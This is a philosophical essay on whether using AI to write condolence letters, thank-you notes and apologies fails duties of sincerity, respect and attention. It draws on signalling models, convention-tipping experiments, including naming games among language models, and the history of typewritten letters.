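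In *Truthfulness without Truth*, Hazlett rejects the view that lying is bad because false beliefs are bad, and appeals instead to the badness of false promises. On his account, lying is wrong partly because of a convention if Hume was right about promising, but it need not be if Scanlon was right. The walker with the branch made no promise and told no lie, so his case doesn't depend on this dispute. At least some of the duty not to deceive would survive any change of custom. Convention has more influence over how much information people must volunteer and which words count as telling somebody something.

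The phrase "Yours sincerely" shows how much convention can affect what counts as sincere. A tenant who loathes his landlord may put it at the end of a furious letter about damp. The phrase is literally false, but it deceives nobody, because both of them know that letters end this way. The tenant doesn't expect the landlord to treat it as evidence of his feelings, and he would reveal more about them by leaving it out.

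The same thing could happen to a sentence such as "I have thought about your father all week." If AI systems put it in every letter of condolence, and everyone knew they did, the old colleague could send it to the daughter without deceiving her, even if he hadn't thought about her father at all. Nobody would have become less sincere, but a colleague who really had thought about her father all week could no longer tell her so in those words.

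The sentence is more likely to mislead before everyone knows it is a formula, because some readers will still believe it. If it is false and the colleague knows the daughter will believe it, he deceives her, even if half the country would have taken it as a formula. Copying the letter out by hand raises the same problem. Convention determines whether handwriting suggests that the writer chose the words, but that does not excuse him for taking advantage of what she will think.

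### Acknowledgment

Hume noticed that good manners vary while what they express stays the same. He wrote that a Spanish host leaves his house before his guest to show that he is leaving the guest master of it, while in other countries the host shows his regard by walking out last. *Appearing Respectful* (Buss, 1999) uses this example and adds that the gesture pleases only a guest who understands it, so a Spaniard visiting one of those other countries might be offended.

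Buss thinks respect has two parts. We acknowledge people indirectly when we let their interests limit what we do, and directly when we treat them politely, which in effect tells them that we recognise their worth. To show that indirect acknowledgment is not enough, she imagines a community where everyone leaves everyone else free to run their own lives and nobody worries that this will change. A woman there could still study her fingernails whenever Buss tried to talk to her. This would violate none of Buss's rights to choose and act, but Buss thinks the woman would still fail to treat her with respect.

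Calhoun's *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) separates the two parts in a similar way. In her example, repeated in Love's *Civility* (2017), a man carefully walks around his neighbour's lawn while sarcastically telling him not to worry about his precious grass. The man does what his neighbour wants but is still uncivil. For Calhoun, civility means displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness, and the display must use a "common language" that the other person can understand. The wider society decides what counts as such a display, whatever the individual intended.

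The duty to display respect need not be conventional just because the display is. The word for "fire" differs from one language to another, but people everywhere ought to warn a neighbour whose house is burning, and any language the neighbour understands will do. Buss makes a similar point about the dinner table. If people gave up "please" and "thank you" and said "you are worthy of respect" when they wanted the salt, they would have found an odd new way of being polite rather than a way to do without politeness. *In Defense of Ritual Propriety* (Stalnaker 2016) reaches much the same position, that ritual propriety is a virtue in all times and places, although prevailing norms determine what it requires.

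But this answer assumes that people owe each other some display of respect. Buss doubts that anyone can prove this, though she argues for it. One of her arguments is that rudeness can make people doubt their own worth, which would be puzzling if politeness had nothing to do with acknowledging that worth. A defender of the deflationary view could reply that rudeness hurts because people have learned what it means, and that the ordinary duty not to hurt them is enough to explain why it is wrong. Buss also says that the duty to be polite is no more negotiable than the duty to keep promises. But Hume's followers think promising itself depends on a convention, so for them the comparison offers less support than she intends.

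Even if Buss is right, her argument supports a general duty to show respect more clearly than any particular duty. People need ways of showing respect, but they may not need one for every occasion. Nadia's friends could drop the thank-you letter and still show each other respect at the front door. Condolence is harder to drop, because the bereaved can easily take silence for indifference. But a community might deliberately leave the bereaved in peace for a month, and if everyone understood why, the silence would be an acknowledgment of their loss.

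Love objects that Calhoun's view gives convention too much power. In his example, Mina lives under a dictator whom most of the population practically worships, and guests show respect for their hosts by blessing the dictator as they enter the house. Mina can't do this in good conscience, perhaps because the regime killed her family. When her neighbours invite her to dinner, she bows to them and thanks them instead. On Calhoun's account she seems to have failed to display respect, though she acted out of love. Love would rather let Mina explain herself and find another gesture that she and her hosts can agree on.

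Mina's case is less of a problem for Buss, who says that we may have to break our own code of manners when the other person would misread it. The point of manners is to let someone know that we recognise her worth, so we have to consider how she will take what we do. This also gives the colleague a reason to write his own letter if he knows that the daughter will see an AI draft as a slight, even if his own friends might think nothing of it. If he doesn't know, his intentions at least partly excuse him, but she still doesn't get the acknowledgment he meant to give.

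The early Confucians thought such forms shape people's feelings as well as communicate them. Their word *li*, usually translated as "ritual", covers funerals and court ceremony but also greetings, meals and the receiving of gifts. Olberding (2015), in *It's Not Them, It's You*, explains that it includes both etiquette, meaning local and contingent rules, and manners, meaning the values behind them, which cultures often share. These correspond fairly closely to the form and the point of a duty. In *The Moral Gravity of Mere Trifles*, Olberding argues that people learn respect by performing it. Parents make a child say "thank you" before she feels grateful so that she will come to feel it, and adults continue to need this sort of practice.

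Olberding's example of an adult habit is not interrupting people. A study by Jacobi and Schweers found that speakers at the US Supreme Court interrupted each female justice, on average, three times more often than each of her male colleagues. If much of this comes from unthinking bias, deciding each time whether to interrupt won't stop it. Someone who trains himself never to interrupt anybody has some protection against prejudices he doesn't know he has.

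If thank-you letters only communicate respect, a well-made letter from a chatbot might be enough. But if writing them also teaches people to notice what others have done for them, someone who delegates every letter loses that practice, even if all his hosts are delighted. Parents' experience is suggestive but doesn't settle how much he loses, which is a question for psychology. Another practice, such as phoning the host the next day, might train him just as well.

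Confucians also disagree about letters written without feeling. Lenman (2024), in *Review of Amy Olberding*, quotes her view that empty politeness is often better than none, but thinks Confucius wanted the feeling to be real. The *Analects*, his collected sayings, condemns rituals performed without respect and funerals conducted without grief. *Moral Exemplars in the Analects* notes that it also suggests mourners do better to express real grief than to worry about formality. Olberding's position is easier to defend for everyday courtesies, where a person who acts politely without feeling it may come to feel it later, which won't happen if a chatbot performs the courtesy instead.

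A related dispute is whether manners create human worth or help people to see it. Buss writes that good manners construct a conception of human beings as objects of moral concern. McPherson, in *Manners and the Moral Life*, worries that this could make people's worth sound like something we invent, and prefers to say that manners reveal a worth that was already there. If McPherson is right, people in a society that abandoned its forms of acknowledgment would still have a duty to respect one another, but they might be worse at recognising it.

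### Attentiveness

Attention looks like the least conventional of the three. Spaniards could have agreed that the host walks out last, but no agreement could make it true that a man listened to his wife while he was asleep, because listening requires taking in what the other person says.

The signs of listening, however, are partly conventional. Buss observes that people learn not to avoid eye contact and also not to stare, and the line between the two depends partly on custom. As a result, the signs don't always match a person's attention. The woman who examined her fingernails was rude, but she may have heard every word. Another listener might nod, murmur and keep his eyes on the speaker while planning his dinner, and his inattention might easily go unnoticed.

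Convention also helps determine when people owe attention and how much. A doctor owes a patient attention during an appointment but not when they meet in the supermarket. Some families talk with the television on, and others switch it off first. People are expected to read a Christmas circular quickly and to give more attention to a friend's letter about her divorce. If these expectations changed, a person could give less attention without doing wrong. For example, the divorced friend might send her letter to eighty people and tell them that reading a summary would be enough.

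But even if a new convention made summaries acceptable, reading one still wouldn't be reading the letter, and the friend who wrote it would be no better heard. Suppose Nadia has an AI system reduce her friend's six pages to four lines and write a reply. She may learn everything she needs to help, but she hasn't paid attention to her friend's own words and has probably missed whatever the four lines left out.

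An argument about official decisions suggests a limit to how far custom could excuse people from listening. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka considers judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the people they decide about. Even if an AI system always reached the same conclusions as human experts, Susienka thinks that leaving high-stakes decisions to it would wrong the defendant or the patient by denying them what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as persons. Someone facing life in prison, or losing insurance cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it will do to their life. The decision-maker must take responsibility for the decision even when it is correct.

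Susienka argues that an AI judge that treated everyone alike, and so arguably as equals, would still not recognise any of them, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share their vulnerability. A human could check and sign each decision, but people under pressure rarely overrule a system that is supposed to know best, and Susienka cites Karen Yeung's warning that such supervisors may mainly take the blame. Whether a signature is enough seems to depend on what the person did before signing. A doctor who studies an AI's recommendation, thinks about the patient and adopts the recommendation as her own judgment has done much of what Susienka asks.

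Susienka means the argument to hold even if AI becomes accurate and unbiased. But a patient whose life depended on the answer might reasonably prefer a more accurate system to a doctor who felt the weight of the choice. The argument is also about decisions, and a friend who listens to bad news usually has none to make. Part of it still applies, because a friend who shares bad news, like a patient, is in a particular relationship and may be going through one of the worst weeks of her life. If she tells Nadia about a diagnosis and Nadia's AI system answers, Nadia still doesn't know that her friend is ill. No convention can change that, and it is hard to see how someone could be a close friend without ever learning such things.

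The friend may still talk to a chatbot when she chooses, since nobody has refused to listen to her, and Nadia need not be available every evening. Susienka wants public deliberation to settle which official decisions humans must still make. Friends similarly have to work out, mostly without discussing it, which news needs a person to listen and which can wait.

### Delegating personal words

The colleague who sent the AI-written letter did know about the death and chose to respond, but he left the work of finding words to the AI. In *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, the Prindle Institute essay with the freelancer, Weirich (2023) asks what, if anything, is wrong with that. The essay begins with a letter written by ChatGPT that Vanderbilt University sent its students after a shooting at another university. Vanderbilt apologised after complaints. Weirich points out that the letter was not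 insincere and that administrators usually write such letters in much the same way, by looking up similar ones, adapting them and passing the draft around for light editing.

Weirich then considers whether people object to using AI for such letters because it reveals how formulaic they are. Most senders would be embarrassed to use a condolence template that offered a choice between "sincerest", "most heartfelt" and "deepest". She thinks this is a poor reason to object. Social scripts are partly unavoidable, and they make many acts of speech possible. A taboo on admitting that one is following a script also disadvantages neurodivergent people, who may find it easier to deal with others when the script is explicit.

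Weirich's own objection is that producing the words is part of thanking or consoling someone. Writing a thank-you note is an act of appreciation, and working out how to express care is an act of care, so some of that is missing when somebody else produces the words. She allows for exceptions. Writing about grief could bring back a past trauma, and a person who can't express what the other person deserves might ask for help precisely because he cares.

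Coming up with the words yourself can't be essential to every such act. Couples marry using vows that other people wrote, and mourners recite prayers that are centuries old. A person who says "I'm sorry for your loss" has offered condolences, even though he didn't come up with the phrase. So if a letter is spoiled when someone else writes it, but a prayer isn't, the reason must involve something besides who wrote the words.

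In another of Weirich's examples, a man sends his new partner a love letter he wrote to his previous one. He found every word himself, but she would still have good reason to be annoyed, because he wasn't thinking of her when he wrote it. This suggests that composing a letter is valuable mostly because it usually makes the writer think about the reader. But a fluent writer can produce a graceful page while thinking about something else, and someone using an AI system might spend an hour remembering the dead man, give it three pages of memories and reject five drafts because they didn't sound like him. The colleague typed in only a name, an illness and one line about the office, and his failure was mainly that he used ChatGPT to avoid thinking about her father.

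When a chief executive's secretary drafts a letter to a supplier, the supplier doesn't assume that the executive chose each word. Everyone understands that the signature means the executive stands behind the letter, so nobody is misled. The same arrangement works badly for a condolence letter to a widow, who wants to know that the executive gave her husband some thought. But unlike an AI, a secretary may have known the man, and can tell the executive that three bland lines won't do.

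A politician's speechwriter also works within a familiar convention, but a ghostwriter for a love letter usually depends on the reader not knowing. The ghostwriter has to learn something about the reader to do the job well, so somebody has thought about her, though she may mind more because it was a stranger. With an AI draft, possibly nobody has thought about her. Weirich treats this difference as secondary, since the freelancer and the chatbot are both outside the relationship. It matters more if the reader wanted someone's attention.

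Having another person write a letter for you takes money or a favour, and that person knows you didn't write it. Few people could have a secretary write to every grieving acquaintance, and readers could often guess who had one. Now a neighbour or a cousin can have AI draft any letter in private for almost nothing. A grieving daughter knows that staff may have written a letter from a chief executive's office, but she has no similar convention for one from her father's old colleague. Until she does, she will probably assume that he wrote it himself.

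## Models and laboratory tests of how conventions hold and collapse

The daughter has good reason to assume that a thoughtful letter comes from someone who cared about her father, because it takes an evening to write and few people would spend an evening on a man who meant nothing to them. Economists call such an act a *costly signal*. It is evidence of a feeling or trait because it is harder for someone who lacks it. We can use simple arithmetic to work out what should happen to letters once anyone can produce a good one in a minute. Laboratory games give some idea of whether its assumptions about behavior are right.

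### A letter as a costly signal

Suppose half of the dead man's old colleagues cared about him and half were indifferent. Writing a personal letter takes a caring colleague 2 units of time and effort. It takes an indifferent one 6, because he has to search for memories of a man he barely noticed. Being thought caring is worth 4 to either of them if the daughter is certain of it, and proportionately less if she is not, so it is worth 2 if she thinks the chance is 50%.

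A caring colleague who writes gains 4 − 2 = 2. An indifferent one would lose 2, so he doesn't write. Before the post arrives, the daughter thinks that any given colleague is as likely to have cared as not. When she gets a letter, she can update that estimate with Bayes' rule, which compares how often caring people write with how often anyone does:

P(cares, given a letter) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

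The letter proves that its sender cared, and silence would have proved that he didn't.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost to 0.5 for everybody. If the daughter went on trusting letters completely, an indifferent colleague would gain 3.5 by sending one. So they all write, and the update becomes:

P(cares, given a letter) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

She learns nothing about the sender's feelings from reading the letter, however lovely it is. Each caring colleague now gains 1.5 instead of 2, and each indifferent one gains 1.5 instead of 0.

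They will probably all keep writing, though. A colleague who stopped would save 0.5, but if the daughter still took silence as a sign of indifference, he would lose esteem worth 2. So people could find it hard to skip the letter long after it stopped being informative.

The signal fails completely here because AI removes the difference in effort between colleagues who care and those who are indifferent. If AI only halved the effort, to 1 and 3, letters would still be some evidence of caring. Some indifferent colleagues would start writing, and each one who did would make the daughter a little less sure that a letter came from someone who cared. Once a third of the indifferent colleagues were writing, no more would start. Three quarters of the letters would then come from people who cared, so a letter would earn esteem worth 3, equal to the effort an indifferent colleague puts into writing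 it.

| | Before AI | AI halves both costs | AI cuts both costs to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a caring sender | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost to an indifferent sender | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Indifferent people who write | None | A third | All |
| Chance that a letter's sender cared | 100% | 75% | 50% |

People might switch to a signal that AI can't make easier, such as travelling to the funeral. Attendance would again show who cared, except that people who cared but were too ill or too poor to travel would look indifferent. Letters had the same defect before AI. A caring colleague with dyslexia, for whom a letter took 5 units of effort, would have stayed silent, and the daughter would have wrongly concluded that he didn't care. AI makes the letter easy enough for him to write.

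Disclosure is another possible response. If everyone could tell which letters AI had written, an unaided letter would take as much effort as before and be equally good evidence. But an indifferent colleague who admits to using AI gains little by writing, while one who keeps quiet may gain as much as 3.5, so the senders whose disclosure would be most useful have the least reason to disclose. Disclosure therefore works only if readers can detect AI writing or senders feel bound to be honest about it. Relying on senders' honesty gives up the main advantage of a signal that takes effort, which is that readers don't have to trust the sender.

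Or people could drop the custom. If all the colleagues stopped at once and the daughter no longer drew conclusions from silence, each colleague would save 0.5 and she would know no less than she does now. But no colleague can bring this about alone.

### Proof of what someone thinks

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) argue in *Undermining Mental Proof* that many social practices depend on "mental proof", an observable action that certifies a fact about someone's mind. Costly signalling is one way to provide it, and it can work even when the action is equally burdensome for everyone, as long as some people benefit from it more than others. An apology may take the same effort from anyone, but someone who wants the friendship to last gains more from it than someone who is about to move away.

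Another way comes from cryptography, where a "proof of knowledge" is a procedure for convincing someone that you know something. Someone who has the knowledge must always be able to pass, and someone who lacks it must almost never pass. A good apology works a little like this. Suppose Nadia makes a joke about Tom's divorce at dinner. "Sorry if I upset you" shows only that she noticed his reaction. If she says that his son was at the table and hadn't been told yet, Tom can see that she understands what she did. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think an apology has to give evidence of both understanding and effort. A heartfelt one that misunderstands the offence fails, and so does an accurate one that seems to have taken no effort.

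AI can interfere with both. Nadia could type two sentences about the dinner and get back a paragraph explaining a harm she had never thought of. She would find this harder in conversation. Cryptographers have long known that it is easier to prove something interactively, because a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance. In person, Tom can ask Nadia what she thinks upset him most. So AI may do more damage to written apologies than to spoken ones, at least while people talk without AI prompting them.

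The argument also applies to groups. Forty letters from people who haven't consulted one another are evidence that the father was widely loved, which no single letter could show. Wojtowicz and DeDeo discuss how people draw similar inferences from opinions posted online. They expect fake opinions to mislead readers at first, and then, once everybody knows how easy they are to produce, to make readers discount sincere opinions too. Attention could also stop being evidence of care. Someone who contacts a crisis hotline may be comforted by the thought that a volunteer valued them enough to listen, and would lose that comfort if they suspected the volunteer was pasting their messages into a chatbot.

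This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that each of us has a limited supply of attention and can't buy more, so thinking hard about one person means neglecting something else. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call this the "one person, one brain" principle. The second is that trust is low. People have some reason to lie, and nothing such as reputation or long acquaintance keeps them honest. Mental proof should therefore matter most between near-strangers and after a quarrel. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect that losing it will most hurt people who have no other way to be believed, such as a student from an unknown college who writes to a professor. Job applications could lose value for the same reason. They also accept that some signals are so wasteful that people would be better off without them, depending on what replaced them.

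The theory does not fully explain why people owe each other letters. If a friend had sat with the father in hospital every day for a month, the daughter would have no doubt that the friend cared, so a letter from him would be worthless as a signal. She might still feel that he had failed her if he never wrote or spoke to her about the death. When letters stop being good evidence of care, people lose one reason to write them but keep any others.

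### Cheaper acts and higher expectations

The arithmetic also took for granted that what people expect of each other stays the same. Danaher and Sætra, whose mobile phone example appeared earlier, list six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and practices, and changed expectations are among them. Technology can

- add options
- change the costs of a decision
- make new relationships possible
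- change the burdens and expectations within existing relationships
- shift the balance of power
- change how people perceive a situation, as ultrasound images did for the foetus.

For letters and apologies, costs and expectations seem to matter most.

Contraception is Danaher and Sætra's main example of a norm shifting because the consequences of breaking it changed. By some estimates, it cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and sex outside marriage went from shameful to widely accepted. Some people who used this new freedom still had children outside marriage, and as their numbers grew, the stigma of doing so faded too, which nobody had planned.

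Technology can also make valuable things harder to obtain. Danaher and Sætra suggest that people may then either settle for a substitute or prize the real thing more. They are writing about truth, but people could respond in the same ways if written evidence of feeling became harder to obtain. Some bereaved people might be content with kind words from any source, while others might treasure a clumsy letter full of crossings-out.

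Danaher and Sætra describe two accounts of how the washing machine changed expectations, without trying to settle which is right. In one, it freed women from hours of laundry, and others then expected them to have careers. In the other, people began to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing than before. AI could change expectations about condolence letters in similar ways. If a letter takes a minute to write, people may think it too slight to be worth demanding, or they may start to expect one from every acquaintance, since nobody can still say they didn't have time.

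*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, sets out weak, moderate and strong versions of its claim that technology changes morality through concepts. Smartphones, for example, led people to expect quick replies, and the versions differ on when that counts as a moral change. On the weak version, it could count by itself, because moral change often involves concepts but doesn't have to. On the moderate version, it counts only when people start applying a concept such as duty, and say that you *owed* them a reply. On the strong version, the concept itself also has to change.

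The reply calls the moderate version plausible without fully defending it. That version fits the difference between what people do and what they think they must do, and it lets researchers look for the point at which people stop being surprised by a missing letter and start to complain. Concepts can also hold back change. If people keep thinking of an AI draft as a letter somebody else wrote, they will probably keep judging it as they judge ghostwriting.

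This list of mechanisms is much more useful for describing a change after it has happened than for predicting one, as the two stories about laundry show.

### Keeping a convention when breaking it pays

In the worked example, indifferent colleagues start writing as soon as doing so benefits them. Real people may be slower to abandon a convention. *How history and convention create norms* (Guala and Mittone, 2010) reports a test of this, which Guala describes in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*. Students at the universities of Exeter and Trento played a simple game anonymously in groups of three. In each round they chose red or blue without communicating, and each earned 10 tokens (about 30 cents) if all three matched. Most groups soon settled on a colour and stuck to it.

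In the tenth and last round, one player in each group learned privately that she could now earn 300 tokens by switching colour, which would leave the other two with nothing. If she stuck to the convention, all three would get 200. Only 29% of the players in this position switched, even though they would never meet the others again.

To test whether the players were simply being fair, the experimenters gave other students the same choice without the nine earlier rounds. Each player saw that two strangers had chosen red, and could either match them for 200 each or choose blue and take 300. This time 68% chose blue. Spending a few minutes pressing the same button as two other people had therefore more than halved the share of players willing to let them down.

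Gratitude to the other players doesn't seem to explain this, because the result was the same when a computer made their moves in the last round. Mere habit doesn't seem to explain it either, because in a later experiment with four tempting rounds instead of one, players didn't become significantly more likely to switch. Guala concludes that a convention gains normative force of its own through repetition, in addition to the reasons Lewis gave for keeping to it.

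But the students may have grown loyal to each other rather than to red. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations, because no group shared nine rounds without also sharing a convention. Guala leaves open whether the pressure comes from a joint commitment of the kind Gilbert describes or from something else. Nobody asked the students whether they thought they had a duty to stay with their colour, although giving up three euros is better evidence that they felt such a duty than mere conformity would be.

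The tempted player also knew the others would find out afterwards what she had done, even if they never learned who she was, whereas the colleague who used ChatGPT could reasonably expect the daughter never to know. The result gives some reason to think people won't all switch to AI as soon as it becomes easier, but it may overstate how many would resist in private.

### How a minority can overturn a convention

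In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people must break with a convention before the rest follow. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired group members at random and showed both partners the same face, and each typed a name for it. Partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players didn't know how big their group was and had no incentive to make the whole group agree, but every group soon settled on a single name.

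The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the players, and by the end an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five groups they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other players adopted it. In one case a single extra confederate determined whether the new name took over.

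A quarter of the players can overturn a convention that the other three quarters follow. In the model, each player remembers roughly the last dozen partners and picks the name that would have matched most of them. Occasionally a player meets a run of confederates and switches to their name, which gives everyone who then meets that player a further reason to switch. These converts soon switch back if there are few confederates, but with enough confederates, new converts appear faster than old ones return.

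Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, changing a convention takes a larger minority when people have longer memories. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the threshold also depends on how people move and whom they meet. Most people receive few letters of condolence and remember them for years, so the threshold for changing that custom could be well above 25%.

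Secrecy makes a bigger difference. In the game, the new name spreads only because both partners see every mismatch. A daughter who mistakes an AI letter for a handwritten one sees no mismatch, so secret use of AI does nothing to tip the convention. Only people who use AI openly and don't apologise for it could tip it. By the same logic, even a small number of people who always write their own letters and say so might protect the custom.

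### Customs that nearly everyone has come to dislike

Centola's players had no reason to prefer either name, but Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members gradually came to dislike what they were all doing. The 1,020 participants were students in San Diego, who played in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, the players met in random pairs and each chose blue or green.

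An early draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), gives the payoffs. At first everyone earned 30 for choosing blue and 20 for choosing green, so blue became the norm. After that, each player had a 10% chance in every period of switching permanently to the opposite preference, and everyone knew this. A majority could be expected to prefer green by the eighth period, and 96% by the thirty-first and last. But if the members of a pair chose different colours, each lost 4 for every other person in the group who had chosen the opposite colour.

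This makes it very expensive to go first. A player who prefers green and chooses it while the other 19 choose blue ends up with 30 − (19 × 4) = −46. If she sticks with blue, she gets 20. More generally, if a share *q* of the others choose green, she can expect

- 30 − 76(1 − *q*)² from green
- 20 − 76*q*² from blue.

The 76 is 19 × 4, and the squares appear because each additional opponent increases both the chance of a mismatch and the loss from it. The two amounts are equal when *q* is about 0.43, so until about 43% of the others have moved, she has no reason to join them unless she thinks her example will lead more people to move.

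None of the six groups that played this version switched to green. By the end, almost everyone preferred green and knew that almost everyone else did too, but they kept choosing blue. When the experimenters raised the reward for green, which lowered the threshold to 30%, all six groups switched. When they instead cut the penalty, which lowered the threshold to 23%, five out of six did.

Some other versions of the experiment are more relevant to everyday customs. When players could set the penalties themselves, only one group in six changed, because players set them too high and often raised them after a costly mismatch. Only one group in six changed when players got quicker information about what others were doing, perhaps because it showed those who tried to change first how few had joined them. With a simple opinion poll in period 14, five of six groups changed.

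The players weren't mistaken about each other's preferences, unlike the imaginary Moldovans at the swimming pool. Andreoni and colleagues contrast their study with one by Smerdon and others, in which players didn't know how preferences were changing and many seemed to think, wrongly, that most of the group still liked the old choice. A custom can therefore survive either because people don't know that others dislike it or because whoever abandons it first would be worse off. A poll helps in both cases. If Nadia's friends were all tired of thank-you letters, one message asking whether anybody would miss them might be enough to end the custom.

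AI could make such a custom harder to drop. In the model, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(*b*/*p*), where *b* is what a person gains by doing what she prefers and *p* is the largest possible penalty. If a chatbot writes the thank-you letters, giving them up saves hardly any effort, so *b* shrinks and the threshold rises towards 50%. The colleagues in the worked example were in a similar position, since each would gain only 0.5 by stopping. People who would have refused to spend an evening on the letters may keep sending them if they take only a minute. But this holds only if the penalty stays the same, and hosts who know that a letter took a minute may stop minding when none comes.

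### What the games leave out

In a naming game, all names work equally well, so players lose nothing once everyone has switched to a new one. People disagree about whether the same is true of condolence letters. If a letter that took an evening to write comforts the bereaved in a way that an instant one can't, even a smooth change from one to the other would be a loss, and no game with interchangeable names could reveal it. In San Diego, the experimenters had made green the better choice, so staying with blue was clearly a failure. Outside the laboratory, a group that keeps an old custom may be trapped in it or may be right to prefer it.

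The games also assume that both partners gain equally from matching. With a condolence letter, the reader loses most if the writer takes a shortcut, so writers could all be content to use AI while readers were worse off. Most people write such letters at some times and receive them at others, which may restrain them a little, but someone who has never been bereaved may not know what he will later miss.

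Above all, the players' choices don't show what they thought they owed each other. A student who stays with blue to avoid losing 46 points needn't believe she would wrong anyone by choosing green. The penalty stands in for blame, but real blame depends on whether people think a complaint is fair, and they may change their minds about that as the custom changes.

### Conventions among language models

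AI systems may also take part in conventions, since they increasingly exchange messages with people and with each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with groups of 24 copies of the same language model. In each interaction, two copies each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. The whole group came to use a single letter with each of the four models tested, which are now several generations old. Groups of 200 did too.

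Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual copies showed no preference at the start. In one test, copies of Llama 3.1 with no record of earlier rounds chose Q and M almost equally often. But after failing with M and then Q, copies went back to M 85% of the time, while those that failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This difference pushed groups towards M. Testing a single copy's first choice would not have revealed the bias.

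Ashery and colleagues also added committed minorities. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2%, about one copy in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was already using. With Llama 3.1, groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed minority. These results vary much more than Centola's, which is a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for people in such experiments.

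Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the copies were forming conventions. They argue that the naming game is well known, so the models may have learned from their training data how it is supposed to end. Ashery's team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model relying on memory would settle on a predetermined letter regardless of its partners' choices, whereas these copies had to adapt to them.

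*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that six newer models reached a convention at the earliest point its test could detect. For the five with full records, copies of the same model matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. They didn't need to learn anything from one another. This is hardly a convention by Lewis's definition, since the copies agree because they are built alike and not because each expects the others to conform. Ashery's team had prevented this shortcut by shuffling the list for every copy.

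Something similar could happen to letters. If millions of people ask the same few models for help writing condolences, their wording may converge even though no sender has adjusted to another. A phrase could then become a formula too quickly for readers to notice.

People would still react to what the models wrote, so the outcome needn't resemble either a human convention or a model's default. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models had to agree on how to describe things, with a different proportion of models in each condition. Adding more models altered how strongly the groups agreed, whose expressions they adopted and what those expressions meant, but it didn't move the results steadily in one direction.

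## What etiquette books and archives show about typewriters, telephones and printed cards

Typewriters, telephones and printed cards each made it easier to do things that once took a handwritten letter or a visit. Some people thought it rude to use them, and we know roughly how those disputes turned out. Etiquette books and advice columns record what their writers thought people owed one another, while office files and newspaper reports show some of what people did.

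### Typewriters

The best-known story about the early typewriter concerns a man who took a typed letter as an insult. In *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a radio series on the history of technology, a backwoodsman replies that nobody has to print his letters for him, adding, "I kin read writin." In *A century of QWERTY*, a newspaper article from the 1970s, an angry man carries the letter into an office and shouts that he can read writing. Neither version names the man or the sender, and the two differ on how he responded. The story may be true, or it may have started as a joke about country people.

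Government files are better evidence. American Diplomacy's *Technology and Foreign Affairs* (1997), a history drawn from State Department records, reports that many people around 1900 did think typed letters discourteous. Some thought a typed page implied that the recipient couldn't read handwriting. Others found it impersonal because they assumed a clerk had typed it. The second complaint is odd, since clerks had also written out many of the handwritten letters, and a handwritten note from an ambassador counted as courteous even when the handwriting was a clerk's.

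The files also show that diplomats gave up handwriting gradually, starting with enclosures. The American legation in Madrid got a typewriter in 1893. At first its staff wrote their notes to the Spanish foreign ministry by hand and typed only enclosures and the copies of those notes that they sent to Washington. They sent Washington their first typed report in September 1894. The legation in Peking began typing enclosures in 1897 and reports the next year. The British embassy in Washington sometimes typed long enclosures by the end of the 1890s, but its ambassador, Julian Pauncefote, still used handwriting for notes after 1900.

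Handwriting seems to have lasted longest in correspondence between governments, though there were exceptions. Judging by its file copies, the State Department was typing its notes to the Spanish embassy in 1901, two years before it typed instructions to its own legation in Lima. Some small posts were slow to switch because they had no typewriter. Nobody had to announce a new rule, because offices stopped writing by hand as the volume of messages grew. The Department handled 37,000 in 1897 and 94,000 in 1907.

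Private letters changed much more slowly. An 1898 article predicted that typed letters between friends would become as acceptable as gummed envelopes. It supported this with an anecdote about envelopes, but Pessimists Archive's *The Prejudice Against Typewritten Letters* points out that the events in it never happened. A quarter of a century later, the prediction had only partly come true. Thornborough (1924), in *The Etiquette of Letter Writing*, observed that close friends were increasingly typing to each other. She still ruled out the typewriter for strictly social letters and for letters to anyone known to dislike it, and said that people took a handwritten letter as the greater compliment.

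In the 1960s, some people still insisted that condolence notes be handwritten. *Etiquette and Typed Personal Letters* (Graber, 2026) reprints a 1969 letter to the advice columnist Ann Landers from a woman whose handwriting nobody could read. She had typed a note to a friend whose husband had died, and another friend told her it would have been better to send nothing. Landers sided with the typist. Two years earlier, a reader with arthritis had asked a rival columnist, Abigail Van Buren, whether she should apologise for her condition in every letter she typed. Van Buren replied that she never thought about whether typed notes were proper.

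These letters are better evidence of ordinary beliefs than the columnists' answers. One woman blamed another for typing, and a third expected blame and had her excuse ready, which is how people behave when they accept a social norm. Two letters can't show how many people still accepted it, but the norm had clearly outlived its counterpart in business by some sixty years, even though Emily Post, the best-known American writer on manners, was typing letters to her friends by 1940.

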